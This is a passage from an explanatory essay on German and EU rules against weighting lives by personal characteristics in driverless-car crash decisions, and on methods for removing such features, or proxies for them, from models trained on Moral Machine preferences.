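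The Act is narrower than Rule 9 in some respects. Section 1e doesn't ban offsetting victims against one another and has no rule about people who are not involved. The Act's separate requirements for cars with a driver who must be ready to take over don't cover personal characteristics.

### The European rules

In the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a group of independent experts doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They recommended instead accepting a car's behaviour if it results from a general way of distributing risk that makes roads safer and protects different kinds of road users more equally. They also wanted cars to take extra care around pedestrians and cyclists, so that these groups would be as well protected as others. Like the German commission's rules, these recommendations are not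 binding.

The binding rules followed in August 2022 with Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles throughout the EU. Its current text contains a ban very similar to Germany's. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next clause forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. This prevents manufacturers from selling cars that protect their passengers at the expense of others, which many of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants wanted to buy.

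Both bans remained in force in 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the 2022 regulation in March, mainly to add requirements for cars that park themselves, but left the annex with the two clauses unchanged. It also cites the need to align EU law with the work of a United Nations body on vehicle standards. In June that body adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

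So far, these bans apply to few cars. In *Autonomes Fahren* (May 2026), the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, reported that neither driverless cars nor cars with a standby driver had reached the German market in significant numbers. The EU had limited approvals for driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year, and the March amendment lifted this limit first for self-parking cars.

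### Taking a feature out of a learned model

Neither ban specifies how a manufacturer should apply it to a model that has already learned from people's choices. Deleting the weights on personal features seems the simplest method, but the result can depend on an arbitrary detail of the model. With Noothigattu and colleagues' features, as explained earlier, a researcher can move value from every character to the total without changing any prediction. The invented respondent from earlier can therefore have any of these sets of weights:

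| | Total | Child | Adult | Elderly person | Value of any life after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Version 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Version 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

All three versions make the same choices until someone deletes the weights on the characters. This respondent also subtracts 0.3 for swerving, so after the deletion a car using version 1 will never swerve, however many people it could save. A car using version 2 will swerve if that saves at least two more people, and one using version 3 will swerve to save one more. A designer who deletes the weights therefore has to decide separately how much each life should count.

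Refitting the model without the personal features avoids this problem, because the people's choices then determine a common value for each life. But a permitted feature can stand in for a banned one. Suppose the data also record whether people are on foot or riding a kick scooter, and respondents care about age but not about scooters. Of the scooter riders, 80% are children and 20% are adults. Of the people on foot, 20% are children, 60% are adults and 20% are elderly. The average value of a life is then:

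Scooter riders: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

People on foot: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

A model refitted without age as a feature will learn roughly these values, so it will favour scooter riders. Suppose the car has to choose between a random rider and a random pedestrian, and exactly one of them is a child. The child is the rider in 94% of such cases, so the model almost always spares the child.

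To prevent this, researchers can include age when they fit the model, so that the scooter gets its true weight of zero, and then enter the same age for everyone when they use the model. This requires recording people's ages. The Moral Machine's data are less vulnerable to this problem than data from real streets, because the site assigned crossing signals and positions at random, so neither can reveal a character's age.

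A manufacturer could also override the model's decisions without changing the model. A separate program would swap the personal characteristics of the two groups and rerun the model. If the model then chose to save the other group, the characteristics must have determined its decision, and the car would follow a fallback rule such as a coin toss.

The table compares the methods for a car that must swerve either left or right, so the penalty for swerving cancels out. "Weights deleted" assumes that each life then counts 0.5.

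| Choice | Original model spares | Weights deleted | Refitted without age | Decision overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child or an adult, both on foot | Child | Coin toss | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| A child on a scooter or an adult on foot | Child | Coin toss | Child | Coin toss |
| A child or three elderly people, all on foot | Child | Three elderly people | Three elderly people | Coin toss |

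In the last row, the first two methods save three people, while the override saves two on average. An override removes the influence of age but also discards the other reasons for the decision, including the number of lives. It also can't detect stand-ins for age. If the program tested the refitted model by swapping the ages of the child on the scooter and the adult on foot, the model's decision would not change, because age is not one of its inputs. To find the problem, someone would have to compare how often the model spares children and adults across many scenarios.

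Networks that turn camera images directly into steering are even harder to correct. They have no separate weight on age for an engineer to delete. Retraining them without age labels wouldn't remove information about age either, because the images would still show how tall people are and how they move.

Vulnerability is another possible stand-in. Under the EU regulation, a car's strategy for avoiding or reducing collisions should take vulnerability into account. Elderly people are more likely to die from the same impact, so a car that estimated injuries from age would protect them more, the opposite of what the Moral Machine's respondents preferred. It is debatable whether this counts as weighting by a personal characteristic. Elsewhere the regulation uses "vulnerable road users" for groups such as pedestrians and cyclists. If vulnerability in this clause also means not being protected by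 a car body, the two requirements are compatible.

The approval process may not reveal a stand-in for a personal characteristic such as age. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The manufacturer submits documents and test results, and the authority assesses them, makes spot checks and carries out some tests itself. The manufacturer's analysis must cover how the system decides on emergency manoeuvres. The guidance concentrates on testing and adds nothing about the clause on personal characteristics. An authority can't stage fatal crashes with real children and adults, so it would have to request simulated results broken down by age.

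### Rules first, preferences second

Many proposals combine rules with learned preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues put the law first, and Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm uses people's preferences only to break ties. A hybrid of this kind for driverless cars in Germany would leave only some of the Moral Machine's nine factors to the public.

| Factor | What the rules require | What preferences could still decide |
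|---|---|---|
| Species | Human life comes first | Nothing |
| Age, gender, fitness, status | No weighting by personal characteristics | Nothing |
| Passengers or pedestrians | People outside must not rank below passengers | Whether people outside should rank higher |
| Number of lives | No explicit rule in either binding text | Possibly how much numbers count |
| Crossing legally | No explicit rule in the clauses on unavoidable risk | Possibly how much fault counts |
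| Staying on course | No explicit rule in the clauses on unavoidable risk | Whether to favour it |

Rule 9 does not list social status among its examples, but "personal characteristics" is broad enough to include it. Crossing on red is probably not a personal characteristic, because it is something a person does. The public would therefore have the most freedom over some of the weakest preferences in the data, such as those for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

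Using people's preferences to break ties is difficult because two paths rarely carry exactly the same risk. Suppose a designer treats expected deaths as tied if they differ by no more than 0.05. Paths A, B and C have 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08 expected deaths, and people prefer C to B and B to A. In pairwise comparisons, C beats B and B beats A, but A beats C because A is safer by more than 0.05. The designer could instead let people's preferences choose among all paths within 0.05 of the safest. B then wins, but if A becomes impossible, C is close enough to the safest remaining path and beats B. The car would change its decision because it lost an option it wasn't going to take, which is the kind of instability Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to avoid. Rounding the risks to fixed steps solves both problems, but almost identical risks can then round to different values.

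Kim, Donaldson and Hooker have a more basic objection to designs that treat ethical rules as limits on what a machine may learn from observation. A machine that learns moral norms within those limits still derives an "ought" from an "is", and one that learns only facts can't work out from them what it ought to do. The objection is weakest when every option within the limits is acceptable, as when a country decides which side of the road to drive on. It is stronger when the choice is between three people who cross on red and one who crosses on green, because many people would think one of the options is wrong.

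One hybrid approach uses ethical principles to set the conditions an action must meet, and observation to check whether it meets them. Under one principle, people may act on a set of reasons only if those reasons could still apply when everyone acted on them. If ambulances used their sirens on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore them, and the sirens would no longer save time. Researchers could survey drivers about how they would react. Another principle requires the action with the greatest expected benefit among those that satisfy the other principles. Whether a car should join traffic without waiting for a gap then depends partly on local opinion, because doing so is dangerous where other drivers consider it unacceptable and don't expect it. In both examples, people's answers serve as evidence about an action's consequences rather than as votes on whether it is right.

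Their third principle forbids actions that are certain to defeat other people's legitimate plans without their consent. They apply it to a case where a pedestrian runs in front of a car and another car is following closely behind. Braking might cause a collision, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the driver should brake, whatever the public thinks. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, however, someone is certain to die whichever way the car goes. The principle would seem to rule out both actions, so the car would need some other way to choose.
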